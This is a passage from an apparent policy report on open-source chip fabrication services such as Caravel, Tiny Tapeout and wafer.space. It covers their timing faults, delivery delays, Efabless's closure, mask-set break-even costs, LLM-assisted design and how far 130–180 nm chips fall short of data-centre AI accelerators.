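An operator could still build on this software. To run LVS itself, it would need the customer's netlist as well as the layout, which would give it a better starting point for working out what the circuit does. The comparison with a reference frame also shows that software can automatically confirm that a fixed block is present. A regulator could ask operators to put a required feature in the frame, although this would achieve little if the customer's circuit could work without it.

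### Faults that passed the tests

Google's first run in 2020 had a serious timing fault in Caravel itself, so it affected every customer. Hackaday's *Remoticon 2021 Matt Venn Helps You Make ASICs* (2022) reported that the tools had missed hold violations and that the clock network was wrong. Messages from Efabless confirm the fault. When the first wafers came back, Efabless reported trouble controlling the input and output pins but did not yet know the cause.

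Caravel sends settings to its pins through a shift register, a chain of flip-flops in which each bit should move one place per clock tick. A hold violation between two flip-flops can make a bit skip ahead a place, so the settings end up at the wrong pins. A customer's circuit in the middle of the chip might still work, but it would be hard to send signals in or read results out.

In October 2021, Jeff DiCorpo announced in *Update for OpenLANE Timing Issues and MPW-2 / 3* that Efabless had found the cause. The company changed how OpenLane handled the clock network and made the software stop if it could not correct a timing error. Four days later, *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects* warned that older versions of OpenLane had reported success on designs that still contained hold violations. Customers' own circuits could therefore be faulty too, even if their pins worked.

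Efabless had delayed the second run to correct Caravel, but the chips that arrived in 2022 still had hold violations. The faults differed from chip to chip, according to DiCorpo's *Monday MPW-2 Update* (2022), so engineers wrote an automatic test to map them in each one. In a later DiCorpo update covering 18 chips, only four could set up all their pins, while many of the others managed 70 to 85%. Efabless planned to give customers equipment for finding both a chip that worked for their project and a sequence of settings that compensated for its faults. Twelve of the 40 projects were analogue, and the problem did not affect their analogue pins.

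The *Monday MPW-2 Update* of 19 September 2022 reports that a commercial timing tool from Synopsys, a leading vendor, found only one of the hold violations that engineers had seen in bench tests. The Synopsys tool used wire estimates from an open tool, so the result does not show which part of the process was at fault. A week later, Efabless had analysis and simulations that matched the failures in the chips.

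DiCorpo then described a redesign of Caravel, with final checks in both open and commercial software. Customers on the seventh run had to do a new timing check on the connections between their circuit and the frame, and to specify default pin settings that would apply even if Caravel's processor failed. Paying customers had problems too, and DiCorpo (2022) told them in *Shuttle Update* that Efabless would resubmit two paid runs to the foundry with the corrected frame.

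Efabless did not get the frame fully working until 2023. In *Taping Out Open Source Silicon in Practice*, Wright (2023) reports problems on the first five runs and the first success on SKY130 and GF180MCU in May and June of that year. However, a comment under the Hackaday article, apparently from the engineer Matt Venn, says that his chips from the first run were "working pretty well".

Individual small designs can also fail. During a public test of chips from an early Tiny Tapeout run, one circuit counted from 4 to 9 instead of from 0 to 9. Tiny Tapeout's *TT02 Premiere* suggests a timing violation as a possible cause. Most of the other designs in that test worked.

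Professional teams also produce chips that fail. DiCorpo's message of 29 October 2021 cites a 2020 industry survey in which fewer than a third of custom chip projects succeeded at the first attempt. Anyone planning to replace regulated chips with their own should budget for more than one run, even if the operator accepts the first layout.

### How much skill it takes

Newcomers have had designs accepted since the beginning. Efabless said that over half the projects in the first two runs came from people who had never designed a chip before. Slides from Venn's Zero to ASIC Course put the share of first-time designers at 60%, but it is unclear for which run. SkyWater gave a similar figure for the first run, but for developers who were not chip specialists. Together these figures support "more than half" as the newcomers' share of submissions, but they don't measure how many of the chips worked.

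Since then, Tiny Tapeout has made the first attempt much easier. Beginners can connect logic gates on screen in a tool called Wokwi and leave the layout to the template. Tiny Tapeout had helped people manufacture more than 2,000 designs by January 2026, according to *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), a paper on teaching chip design. One 2026 run included "Samuel's first chip" and an exercise from a Tiny Tapeout workshop, according to the design list in Tiny Tapeout's *All-Digital Supply Droop Detector*. Boot-camp students submitted small processors and a controller for the rear lights of a Ford Thunderbird to another run, listed in Tiny Tapeout's *Chip ROM*.

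After a workshop, someone with no background in electronics can get a simple logic circuit accepted, but fitting a more ambitious design into the same space takes considerably more knowledge. The designer of the animation circuit replaced a table of sine values with a few additions and bit shifts, built a small divider for the perspective, and designed the music around patterns that need few gates. A larger slot reduces the need to save space, but it also leaves more circuit to test.

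Repairing Caravel required deeper expertise. In *Growing the Team*, published that September, Wishart (2022), the chief executive of Efabless, admitted that gaps in critical skills at the company had caused part of the trouble. Efabless hired Andy Wright, who had led product development at the chip maker Cypress, including products on the same SkyWater process. A small group can rely on work like his if it stays inside a proven frame, but it has to supply that expertise itself if it builds a whole chip, with its own pins, power supply and clock.

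### Chips designed with language models

Language models can write Verilog, which reduces the skill needed for the first step. But claims about "AI-designed chips" can refer to anything from a simulated circuit to a working product.

The best-known early example is Chip-Chat, a 2023 project at New York University in which engineers designed a small processor in conversation with a language model. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) confirms that the design went to manufacture on a shared SkyWater run. It groups Chip-Chat with projects whose evidence ranged from simulations and expert ratings to laboratory demonstrations. None had a record of use in a product.

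Efabless held a contest for AI-generated designs that same year, announcing it on 19 May and closing entries on 3 June. Six small teams, five of which had never used Caravel or OpenLane, submitted designs, and all six passed the precheck, according to Wright. One entrant, Hammond Pearce, went from an idea to a finished layout alone in less than three weeks. The contest is good evidence that newcomers with a language model could produce an acceptable layout within weeks, even with 2023 models, although Wright was promoting his employer's service and passing the precheck does not show that a chip works.

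*Natural Language to Verilog* (2024) describes how ChatGPT needed plenty of correction while helping to produce a small neural network for SKY130. The six modules listed came to 179 lines of code and took 86 rounds of conversation. People had to point out syntax errors, missing inputs and numbers too large for the space reserved for them. The finished layout passed the final tests, but that alone does not show how a manufactured chip would perform.

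*PrefixLLM*, which also stops at the layout, used a language model to design an eight-bit adder with an area of 687 square micrometres, about 11% smaller than a standard design. *NL2GDS* (Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process, turning a plain-language description into a GDSII file. It reports reductions of up to 36% in area and 70% in power compared with baseline designs on standard test circuits from the 1980s. Those savings are software estimates, and the test circuits are much simpler than an AI accelerator.

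*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven larger designs that a student competition produced in October 2026 for a ChipFoundry run. All of them passed the final layout tests. One of the two best was an encryption accelerator with its own small processor. It occupies 0.149 mm², less than 2% of the customer's area in Caravel, and has a clock speed of 57 MHz. The other, a controller for exchanging data between chips, is about a quarter of the size and runs at 71 MHz. These figures come from layouts ready to manufacture, not from measurements of finished chips. Students used a language model to write and revise the code, and used simulators and layout tools to decide which revisions to keep. According to the paper, the model did not design a correct chip by itself.

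Evidence from silicon in use is much rarer. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* presents its own encryption hardware as a case of deployed silicon and reports nothing comparable in earlier work. It notes that QiMeng, a project to automate processor design, did get a processor running, but prepared that chip for manufacture with older software, from before the project adopted language models.

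A language model mainly helps a group trying to avoid a mandated feature by saving time on writing and revising code. The group must still decide what to simulate and be able to recognise a wrong answer, because a layout with a logic error can pass all 16 of ChipFoundry's tests.

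## How long a run takes, how it scales and how it fails

Once an operator has accepted a layout, the customer usually waits four to nine months for chips. Some designers waited fifteen months because the intermediary between them and the foundry ran out of money, and hundreds of designs on another run had to start again elsewhere. For someone who wants tens of thousands of chips, a private mask set is cheaper than a shared run.

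### From the closing date to delivery

Tiny Tapeout publishes the dates of its runs, which are a good record of how long small customers wait. The table covers its public runs on SkyWater's process that closed between 2022 and September 2024 and reached customers. The last column shows the time from when Tiny Tapeout stopped taking designs to when it shipped its kits, which are circuit boards carrying the finished chip.

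| Run | Closed | Chips arrived | Kits shipped | Days from closing to shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT02 | 2 Dec 2022 | 17 Oct 2023 | 25 Jan 2024 | 419 |
| TT03 | 23 Apr 2023 | 15 Jan 2024 | 28 Mar 2024 | 340 |
| TT04 | 8 Sep 2023 | 26 Mar 2024 | 24 May 2024 | 259 |
| TT05 | 4 Nov 2023 | 10 Jun 2024 | 5 Jul 2024 | 244 |
| TT06 | 19 Apr 2024 | 4 Nov 2024 | 7 Dec 2024 | 232 |
| TT07 | 1 Jun 2024 | 25 Nov 2024 | 15 Jan 2025 | 228 |
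| TT08 | 6 Sep 2024 | By 29 Sep 2025 | 1 Dec 2025 | 451 |

Each run up to TT07 was quicker than the one before, and the wait fell from nearly fourteen months to seven and a half. Mounting the chips and sending out the kits took 25 to 100 days of the wait. TT08 took almost twice as long as TT07 because Efabless closed while the chips were waiting to be packaged.

Operators' forecasts were too optimistic. Efabless' *Our Platform* scheduled 115 to 140 days between tapeout and delivery for four paid runs in 2022. Efabless promised the last of these, which included TT02, for 9 March 2023, but TT02's chips arrived seven months late. Engineers were still repairing the Caravel frame at the time, which probably explains much of the delay. Tiny Tapeout's *TT04 closes* (2023) was closer, with a forecast of chips in February 2024 and boards in March. The kits went out in late May.

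Deliveries have not become faster since. Tiny Tapeout estimated that kits from two runs that closed in September 2025, one at SkyWater and one at IHP, would ship in mid-April 2026, about seven months later. An earlier IHP run closed in March 2025 with an estimated delivery date of 1 February 2026, but Tiny Tapeout (2026) was describing the run's chips as "freshly packaged" on 26 February. Tiny Tapeout expects chips from TTIHP26b, an IHP run that closed in 2026 with 123 designs, in June 2027 and plans to ship them that August.

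wafer.space has been quicker, partly because it delivers bare dies. The plan in wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 1* was to send the layouts to GlobalFoundries on 5 December 2025, have wafers back by the end of February and ship dies on 15 March. W and Ansell (2026), in *Wafers received, sorting robot progress*, announced the first shipments in the week of 19 April, about four and a half months after the deadline for designs. Manufacturing took 12 weeks, according to Ansell (2026), in *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*. The plan had allowed the same, so the lost month probably went on preparation beforehand or on cutting and sorting afterwards. A robot picks up and inspects the dies one at a time, and each slot means a thousand of them.

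For its second run, wafer.space set a design deadline of 14 July 2026 and promised to ship early in the fourth quarter. Twelve weeks from 14 July is 6 October, so that schedule leaves almost no time for cutting and sorting. Cadence allowed more time for its second SKY130 run, which it closed on 16 January 2026, expecting to deliver bare dies in July, depending on SkyWater's schedule.

If a group trying to replace regulated chips needed a second attempt, the two runs would take fifteen months at TT07's pace, or nine at the pace of wafer.space's first run, plus the time to find and fix the fault.

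### Why Efabless closed

Until early 2025, small customers reached SkyWater mainly through Efabless, which combined their layouts into one file for the foundry and returned packaged chips. Tiny Tapeout relied on places in Efabless's paid runs.

Efabless closed with almost no warning. Less than a month earlier, its chief executive, Michael Wishart, had promised "a bright future" and cited 50 academic institutions as users and 80 commercial designs sent for manufacture. The company then posted a notice saying it had stopped operating "until further notice" because of "funding challenges". Halfacree reports in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* that sources pointed to a grant that never arrived, while Tiny Tapeout says an expected funding round fell through. Both could be true, and in either case customer revenue was not enough to keep the company running.

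On 7 April 2025, Efabless transferred all its assets to a company affiliated with Sherwood Partners, which would sell them and pay the creditors. California law provides for this as an alternative to bankruptcy. The sale terms in Efabless' *Express interest* (2025) set a deadline of 13 June for offers, kept each bidder's name secret from the others and gave almost no guarantees about the assets.

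ChipFoundry, the company DiCorpo and Kassem had started, announced on 3 September that it had acquired Efabless's technology, including 15 patents and three pending applications (ChipFoundry, 2025). Tiny Tapeout had been selling tiles on ChipFoundry's first run since June, so the new service did not depend on completing the purchase.

### What happened to the designs

Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* described three runs at different stages. The TT08 chips were waiting to be packaged, the TT09 wafers were still inside SkyWater's factory, and TT10 was open for designs. Tiny Tapeout did not know whether it would receive the first two, and it offered refunds to anyone whose chips did not arrive.

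ChipFoundry acquired the TT08 chips and had them packaged. By 29 September 2025, Tiny Tapeout had received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies, "after a long period of uncertainty, and a lot of discussions and help". Initial tests found working silicon. Each chip carries 135 designs, so there were fewer than two chips, packaged or bare, for each design.

TT09, with 369 designs, was the largest run Tiny Tapeout had closed up to then. SkyWater had only begun to process the wafers. Tiny Tapeout thought they were unlikely to be finished, and it cancelled TT10.

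Tiny Tapeout then tried to get the designs made elsewhere. It moved most of the digital ones from all three runs to IHP, where they formed much of a 547-design chip. It could do this because it had the designers' source code, from which software could generate a new layout for IHP's process. Designs submitted as finished SKY130 layouts could not be moved this way. In June it also submitted the designs to Cadence's first SKY130 run, but Cadence supplies only 40 bare dies per slot, enough for Tiny Tapeout to test the circuits but too few to send to everyone.

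Customers who had paid for a kit could get one from a later SkyWater run at no extra charge or, if they lived in the EU or Switzerland, borrow the IHP version. Designers who entered TT09 before it closed in November 2024 and chose the IHP chip waited more than fifteen months.

The interruption to SKY130 itself was much shorter. Cadence began its service in May 2025, and ChipFoundry took designs that September. If a regulator relied on one operator to check designs, and that operator closed or refused certain customers, others could open within months. But they would probably need the foundry's cooperation, because Cadence and ChipFoundry both still had to send their layouts to SkyWater.

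### Fifty times the volume

After the closure, Tiny Tapeout estimated that if it dealt directly with SkyWater, it would need around 50 times its existing volume to get the same price as before.

It gave no calculation, but the figure is plausible. A SkyWater run had 40 slots, and Tiny Tapeout normally needed one. To keep the mask cost per slot the same, Tiny Tapeout would have to fill the other 39 itself, which alone means 40 times the volume. It would also have to replace the staff and software Efabless had provided, and possibly make up for a price that had been below cost.

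Tiny Tapeout calls the old Efabless runs "subsidized", and outside money still supports much of what it offers. The German research ministry paid for the silicon on its 2025 IHP runs. SwissChips, a Swiss chip-design initiative, paid to adapt Tiny Tapeout's system to IHP's process and later gave Swiss residents free places. The engineers' association IEEE took half the area of a 2026 SkyWater run, with free space for some of its members. Tillitis, a Swedish security company, sponsored the move to GF180MCU.

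Demand has grown, which may make the service less dependent on sponsors. When TT04 closed in 2023, customers had paid for 235 of its 350 tiles. Runs in late 2025 and early 2026 filled 96 to 98% of their area, and the first public GF180MCU run of 2026 sold out two weeks early, so Tiny Tapeout immediately opened another. But a full Tiny Tapeout chip still takes up only part of a production run, and somebody else has to sell the remaining space.

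If sponsors withdrew, prices would rise, but people could still get custom chips made. A student who can afford €50 for a tile may well drop out at several times that price. A group trying to escape a rule would be less likely to drop out, because it could buy a whole slot for about $8,000 or €11,000.

### Other ways to end up without usable chips

A run can fail to start because too few people book. ChipFoundry had to sell half the slots on its September 2025 run in time, or its customers would have waited about two months longer, until the run planned for November. Large foundries impose similar conditions. GlobalFoundries' *Multi Project Wafer Program* lists a month for each run, but the date applies only "once minimum demand is fulfilled", and the company may change the plan.

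wafer.space handles the risk differently. It sells slots through a crowdfunding site with a goal of one dollar, so a campaign cannot fail for lack of orders and wafer.space bears the cost of empty slots. Its delays have come from elsewhere. Ansell (2026), in *Run 2 Deadline Update and Reminder*, gave customers two extra weeks because the website for submitting designs was not ready.

A run can also finish on time and produce faulty chips. After the timing faults on Google's first free run, Efabless sent each project more than 100 bare dies so that anyone with the right equipment could investigate. In *Bringing chips back from the dead*, Munaut (2022) describes getting some of his test chips from that run partly working, though he had expected them to be completely dead. This kind of rescue can show what went wrong, but it takes an expert many hours per chip, so it doesn't help someone who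 needs a thousand identical parts.

Chips from IHP's publicly funded runs are on loan, so the difficulty comes after delivery. Borrowers may use them only for testing and evaluation. Halfacree reports in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs* that the terms forbid commercial use and transfers to other people, and that even lending a chip requires written approval. When the loan ends, borrowers can keep the circuit board even if IHP asks for the chips back. Designers outside the permitted countries can test their circuits only remotely. IHP might not catch someone who broke these terms, but it would have a legal claim to the chips, whereas a seller like wafer.space gives up that claim on delivery.

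IonQ has completed its purchase of SkyWater, according to Verdict's *IonQ closes $1.8bn SkyWater acquisition after US FTC clearance*, so the future of SKY130 runs now depends on IonQ. SkyWater's chief executive, Thomas Sonderman, says the company "remains fully committed" to its foundry customers. But small shared runs are a minor part of a business that also serves defence and aerospace, so IonQ could end them at little cost to itself.

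### Scaling from one slot to a private mask set

A wafer.space customer who needs more than 1,000 chips can simply buy more slots. At some point it becomes cheaper to pay for a mask set that prints nothing but the customer's own design. To find that point, we first need the number of dies on a wafer. A common approximation is

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the round edge. wafer.space's second run used 200 mm wafers and full-slot dies of 20.12 mm², which gives 1,561 − 99, or about 1,460 dies per wafer.

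Foundries seldom publish what they charge for a private mask set. A purchasing file from the University of Central Florida, UCF (2025), contains a quote from the foundry Tower Semiconductor. Tower asked $140,000 for a full set of masks and design support, plus $20,000 for ten wafers. The process makes photonic circuits, which carry light, and needs 27 or 28 masks. The quote includes a discount that the university describes as significant. Rival quotes were $340,000 and about $410,000.

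Ten wafers would yield about 14,600 dies of wafer.space's size for $160,000, or $11 each. Fifteen slots at $7,500 would provide 15,000 dies for $112,500, so at this volume the shared run is still cheaper. Extra wafers from Tower cost $2,000 each, though, or only $1.37 per die. For n dies, the two totals are

slots: $7.50 × n

private masks: $140,000 + $1.37 × n

Buying slots on a shared run costs the same as buying a mask set and wafers at about 22,800 dies. Because customers must buy whole slots and Tower sells extra wafers in groups of five, the actual break-even is 24,000 dies. The 24 slots needed for that many cost $180,000, the same as a mask set and 20 wafers, which hold about 29,200 dies.

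For an ordinary 180 nm process, the best available figures are the 2017 estimates in *Moonwalk* of $105,000 for masks and $790 for a wafer, which lower the break-even to about 15,100 dies. A customer who paid twice Tower's discounted fixed charge would need about 45,700. The evidence is too limited to place the break-even more precisely than somewhere in the tens of thousands.

These calculations leave out yield, packaging and testing. Some dies on every wafer are faulty. If a tenth failed, 22,800 dies would yield about 20,500 working chips. Packaging adds to the cost of both routes. Tower's price also excludes thinning the wafers, cutting them up and testing the dies electrically, while wafer.space's price includes the cutting. Every 50 cents per die that a Tower customer spends on this work raises the break-even point by about 2,000 dies.

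Private masks break even at a far lower volume on SKY130, because Cadence charges at least $10,000 for 40 dies. Based on *Moonwalk*'s 130 nm estimates, a mask set and ten wafers cost $319,500, about the price of 32 Cadence slots. Those slots would provide 1,280 dies, while ten wafers hold more than 14,000 of similar size. A SKY130 customer who needs even a couple of thousand chips therefore has reason to consider private masks or moving the design to wafer.space.

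Buying extra wafers from a shared run does not help much, because most of each wafer holds other customers' chips. wafer.space had taken $167,500 in orders for its second run while sales were still open, enough for about 22 full slots. If 22 designs share a wafer equally, each appears about 66 times, so a $2,000 wafer costs the customer about $30 per copy of its own chip. These orders appear to be enough to cover wafer.space's manufacturing costs without a sponsor. By *Moonwalk*'s figures, the masks and the roughly 16 wafers needed for 1,000 copies of each design would cost about $118,000, excluding wages, cutting and shipping.

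Before it closed, Efabless recommended shared masks for orders of up to 100,000 parts and private masks only for orders of a million or more. This is consistent with a break-even in the tens of thousands because Efabless planned to group several production customers on one mask set, giving each a much larger share of the wafer than on a prototype run. It expected to need 12 wafers to supply a customer with 1,000 parts, but only 200 to 400 for 100,000.

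A buyer who wants 23,000 chips may not be able to get 23 slots at once, since wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* reports that the first run filled up. Private masks avoid this problem and let the customer reorder without waiting for the next shared run. Tower will move an order up the queue for an extra 50 or 100% of the wafer price, if it has room.

But they make mistakes more expensive. Tower charges $8,584 to replace a single mask, more than wafer.space charges for an entire slot. Tower lets customers hold back some wafers before the metal wiring is added, for up to 120 days. If the finished wafers have a wiring fault, the customer can correct the wiring masks and finish the wafers it held back. A fault in the transistors would mean starting again. A careful group would therefore test its design on a shared run first, which adds about $7,500 and four or five months.

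## What a chip made at 130 or 180 nanometres can do

A chip made with one of the open kits is good enough to serve as the controller for most machines. A controller reads sensors, makes simple decisions and switches motors or valves, and one chip is usually enough. The same chip would be very weak as an accelerator, which does arithmetic in bulk for AI. Developers train large models on thousands of the fastest accelerators they can buy, and by a rough estimate it would take more than 100,000 open-kit chips to match one data-centre chip from 2022. A rule on hardware might cover either use.

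### Controllers

The best-measured processor from an open kit is Basilisk, which engineers at ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna designed with free software for IHP's 130 nm process. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025) report in *Basilisk* that the finished chip covers 34 mm² and runs at 62 MHz at its normal 1.2 volts, or 102 MHz at 1.64 volts. It has the parts a processor needs to run Linux, including a 64 KiB cache (fast on-chip memory) and a controller that reads external memory at up to 124 megabytes per second. It also has a USB controller and a video output.

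Design software had predicted 77 MHz for Basilisk, about a quarter more than the chip achieved, so unmeasured clock speeds deserve some scepticism. Sauter and colleagues compare Basilisk with other open 130 nm designs, including a 5 mm² microcontroller (a small processor for control work) at 80 MHz and a larger chip at 12.5 MHz. They label these figures "silicon speed", but each exactly matches the software prediction, so they may be design targets.

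Hobbyists have also made processors that can run Linux. One of them, KianV, uses RISC-V, a free set of processor instructions. Its simpler version runs µLinux, a form of Linux for processors that lack the hardware to give each program its own protected memory. This version was included in TTSKY25b, a SkyWater run of 316 designs that closed in November 2025. Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025) called it the most impressive of them. All its main memory is on other chips, with 16 MiB for storing programs and 16 MiB for running them, according to Tiny Tapeout's *KianV uLinux SoC*. Ansell (2026), in *Taping Out KianV*, says that this version has worked on chips from several Tiny Tapeout runs, but gives no measured clock speed.

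A fuller version, which can run standard Linux, fills a 20.1 mm² wafer.space die and should use about 13 milliwatts. Before the chips arrived, its designer had run Linux on an FPGA and in a gate-level simulation that took a month to reach the login prompt. In June 2026 wafer.space was still shipping the chips, so nobody had yet shown standard Linux running on the silicon. Tiny Tapeout's *KianV SV32 TT Linux SoC* describes another version for IHP's process, with caches built from IHP's ready-made memory blocks.

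Memory often limits a small design. Students in Toronto fitted a processor into about 320 by 200 micrometres on TTSKY25b, but they had to cut its memory from 256 bytes to 64 (IEEE UofT ASIC Team, *SimProc*, 2025).

The same run carried a radio transmitter for WSPR, which amateurs use to send very weak signals over long distances. Tiny Tapeout (2026) lists several cryptographic circuits, along with controllers for a drone, traffic lights and an irrigation system, on a SkyWater run that closed in May 2026. An IHP run in March included a small hash accelerator and an eight-bit microcontroller, according to Tiny Tapeout (2026). These are lists of what people submitted, so they do not show that the circuits work. For GF180MCU, however, Tiny Tapeout's *wafer.space GF180* confirms that its first chip from wafer.space works and shows it displaying a screensaver.

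Open-kit chips could probably do most ordinary control work, though this is a rough judgement from their clock speeds and memory sizes. At Basilisk's 62 MHz, a controller that adjusts a motor 20,000 times a second has 3,100 clock cycles for each adjustment. Pumps, heating systems, household appliances and simple industrial machines rarely need more than that, and a designer who runs out of memory can add a cheap external chip, as KianV's designer did. Open-kit chips would struggle to interpret video or handle a fast network connection.

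### Neural networks on the open kits

Designers have sent many neural-network circuits for manufacture on the open processes, but published measurements of the finished chips are scarce. One of the most fully described designs is OpenSpike, for SKY130 (Modaresi, Guthaus and Eshraghian, 2023), though the paper's figures are from before manufacture. It is a spiking network, in which artificial neurons send each other brief pulses. It stores about 1.06 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does, each as a single bit that stands for +1 or −1. The design would process 48,262 small images a second, and in software tests networks with one-bit weights recognised handwritten digits with 99.12% accuracy.

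OpenSpike needs 33.3 mm². Memory takes up 21.9 mm² of that and holds only about 154 kilobytes. The memory alone is twice the area that customers got inside Caravel, so the design would not have fitted into an ordinary slot on Google's free runs. Its throughput is about 0.1 trillion operations per second, counting a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Because the weights are one bit, these operations are only additions and subtractions, which need far less circuitry than ordinary multiplication.

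*Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) lists two smaller SKY130 circuits as fabricated, one from Tiny Tapeout's TT06 run and one from TT09, but gives no measured speed for either. The TT09 entry is doubtful because SkyWater had barely begun that run's wafers when Efabless closed. Any working copies of the TT09 circuit probably came from a replacement run.

Pai's own design saves space by building the weights into the wiring. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, and software represents it by connecting a transistor to one of two wires or to neither. A test circuit with 2,048 weights went to a SkyWater run in 2026, and Pai expects chips in 2027. Even with this saving, Pai estimates that the largest suitable model for an 815 mm² die, about the largest that a factory can print in one exposure, has roughly 23 million weights. A model with two billion weights would need about 90 such dies. The company Taalas fits eight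 billion weights onto one die with a similar method, using a process of about 6 nm. Nobody could train a model on hardware like this, because the weights cannot change after manufacture.

Small networks can still be useful. The May 2026 run includes designs for circuits to detect a spoken wake word and an irregular heartbeat. These circuits belong with the controllers because they help a single device respond to its surroundings.

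### Matching one data-centre chip

A chip's peak speed at neural-network arithmetic depends on how many multipliers it has and how fast they run:

operations per second = 2 × number of multipliers × clock

The 2 is there because an addition follows each multiplication. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (Gorodecky, 2026) studies a design with four 8-bit multipliers that was sent for manufacture on GF180MCU, where a tile measures about 347 by 161 micrometres. If the four multipliers fill one tile, the 12.92 mm² that wafer.space leaves for a customer's circuit would hold about 925 multipliers. Better arithmetic circuits would not raise that number much, since Gorodecky's improvements save at most 6% of a multiplier's logic area, or 20% of its delay, according to design software.

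Suppose a die has 1,000 multipliers and runs at 50 MHz, a little slower than Basilisk, which is made on a finer process. It can do 2 × 1,000 × 50 million operations per second, or 0.1 trillion, about the same as OpenSpike. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Matching one H100 would take about 20,000 of these dies, and matching Nvidia's later B200 would take more than twice as many.

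At the standard price of $7,500 a slot on wafer.space's second run, 20,000 dies cost $150,000, while an H100 has sold for very roughly $30,000. A fivefold difference in price would not stop a determined buyer, but the comparison so far covers only arithmetic.

Power is a bigger problem. In the model by Khazraee and colleagues, an operation takes about 57 times as much energy at 180 nm as at 16 nm. At that ratio, matching a 700-watt H100 with 180 nm chips would take about 40 kilowatts. The true figure is probably higher, because Nvidia uses a process finer than 16 nm. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $35,000, compared with about $600 for the H100.

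In *AI Chips*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Khan and Mann (2020) modelled the cost of making and running the same AI chip on processes from 90 nm to 5 nm. They found that the electricity to run a chip made on an old process soon costs more than the chip itself. Their model does not cover 130 nm, where the electricity penalty would be greater. Pai more recently estimated that a network with 22 million weights would need 285 mm² of chip area on SKY130 but 4.9 mm² on a simulated 7 nm process.

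In its designers' tests, Basilisk performed at most 18.9 million high-precision calculations per second per watt when multiplying matrices, the central operation in neural networks. The H100's rating at that precision works out at about 5,000 times as many per watt. Basilisk is a general-purpose processor, and a dedicated circuit made on the same process would do much better.

### Why memory and links widen the gap

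The 20,000 dies would match the H100 only if their multipliers never waited for data. KianV's connection to external memory is 16 bits wide, so at 50 MHz it can carry at most 100 megabytes per second. Even at Basilisk's 124 megabytes per second, a die that does 50 billion multiplications a second must do about 400 for every byte it fetches.

Matrix multiplication does allow a lot of reuse. If a die keeps an n × n block of running totals in its own memory, each step brings in 2n numbers and performs n² multiplications:

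multiplications per number fetched = n² ÷ 2n = n ÷ 2

To reach 400, n must be about 800. The die then has to store 640,000 running totals, which take about 2.6 megabytes at four bytes each. At OpenSpike's memory density, that needs around 360 mm², 18 times the area of the whole die.

A designer would have to give up multipliers to make room for memory. If each took half of the usable area, the die could hold a block of about 107 × 107 totals and sustain only 6.6 billion multiplications a second. Matching the H100's peak would then take about 150,000 dies, costing about $1.1 million. A better split would reduce the number of dies, but it would stay above 100,000. These estimates are generous because they assume a 180 nm chip could match SKY130's memory density.

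The dies would also have to exchange results. When many chips train one model, each typically works on different examples, and after every step they combine the changes to the weights that each has calculated. For a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per weight, those changes take up two gigabytes. Basilisk's link to other chips carries 62 megabits per second, so sending the changes once would take more than four minutes. An H100 can send the same data to a neighbouring chip in under five milliseconds.

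A well-funded team could build faster connections than Basilisk's. Khazraee and colleagues list ready-made 130 nm circuits for PCI Express, a standard high-speed link, which cost $250,000 to license in late 2016. Circuits for DDR memory, which is faster than the type KianV uses, cost another $275,000. They list no 180 nm version of either.

The same study rules out processes older than 40 nm for all deep learning. That result depends on the assumption that the chips must answer users quickly, which is why the study fixes the clock at around 600 MHz. Training has no user waiting for each answer, so the cut-off does not prove that training on older chips is impossible. The power, memory and communication that training would need on such chips are stronger reasons to expect that nobody would choose it.

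### Code-breaking and Bitcoin mining

Custom chips made on old processes have beaten much newer general-purpose chips at a few narrow tasks. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine to show that the US government's standard cipher, DES, was no longer safe. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. The machine had around 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 circuits that tried one key after another. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, after searching roughly a quarter of the possibilities.

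The whole project cost less than $250,000. The finest processes in volume production at the time were around 250 nm, so the chips were no more advanced than chips made with the open kits. Two slots on wafer.space's second run, at $15,000, would have been enough for 1,800 dies.

Bitcoin miners did the same fifteen years later. Mining means repeatedly computing a hash, a fixed scrambling of some data, with slightly different inputs until the result meets a target. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early users organised and paid for their own chips, which outperformed anything from Intel, Nvidia or AMD at mining by orders of magnitude. In a passage quoted on the Bitcoin Wiki, Taylor contrasts their tiny budgets with conventional chip projects said to cost $100 million or more.

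The first of these chips to reach the market was the Avalon, which TSMC made on a 110 nm process. Bitcoin Wiki's *List of Bitcoin mining ASICs* dates it to January 2013 and lists its size as 3.976 by 4.056 mm, or about 16 mm², which is smaller than a full wafer.space die. mrb (2013) estimates that designing it and making a first batch cost $200,000 to $300,000, which customers covered by ordering 300 machines at $1,200 each. Each machine used about 240 chips to compute roughly 66 billion hashes a second, compared with 0.68 billion for a leading graphics card of the time.

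A rival company, Bitfountain, put its costs at about $150,000 on a 130 nm process. Khazraee and colleagues later estimated roughly twice that for a 130 nm mask set alone, and $790,000 for developing a Bitcoin chip. They assumed Californian salaries and masks for nine layers of metal, so a frugal team elsewhere could spend far less.

Their model also shows how the advantage changes with the process. Lifetime cost covers both buying and running the hardware.

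| Hardware | Billion hashes per second | Watts per billion | Lifetime cost per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 graphics card | 0.68 | 419 | $2,320 |
| 180 nm server | 121 | 10.8 | $75 |
| 130 nm server | 347 | 4.4 | $34 |
| 28 nm server | 8,223 | 0.45 | $2.91 |
| 16 nm server | 14,687 | 0.22 | $1.38 |

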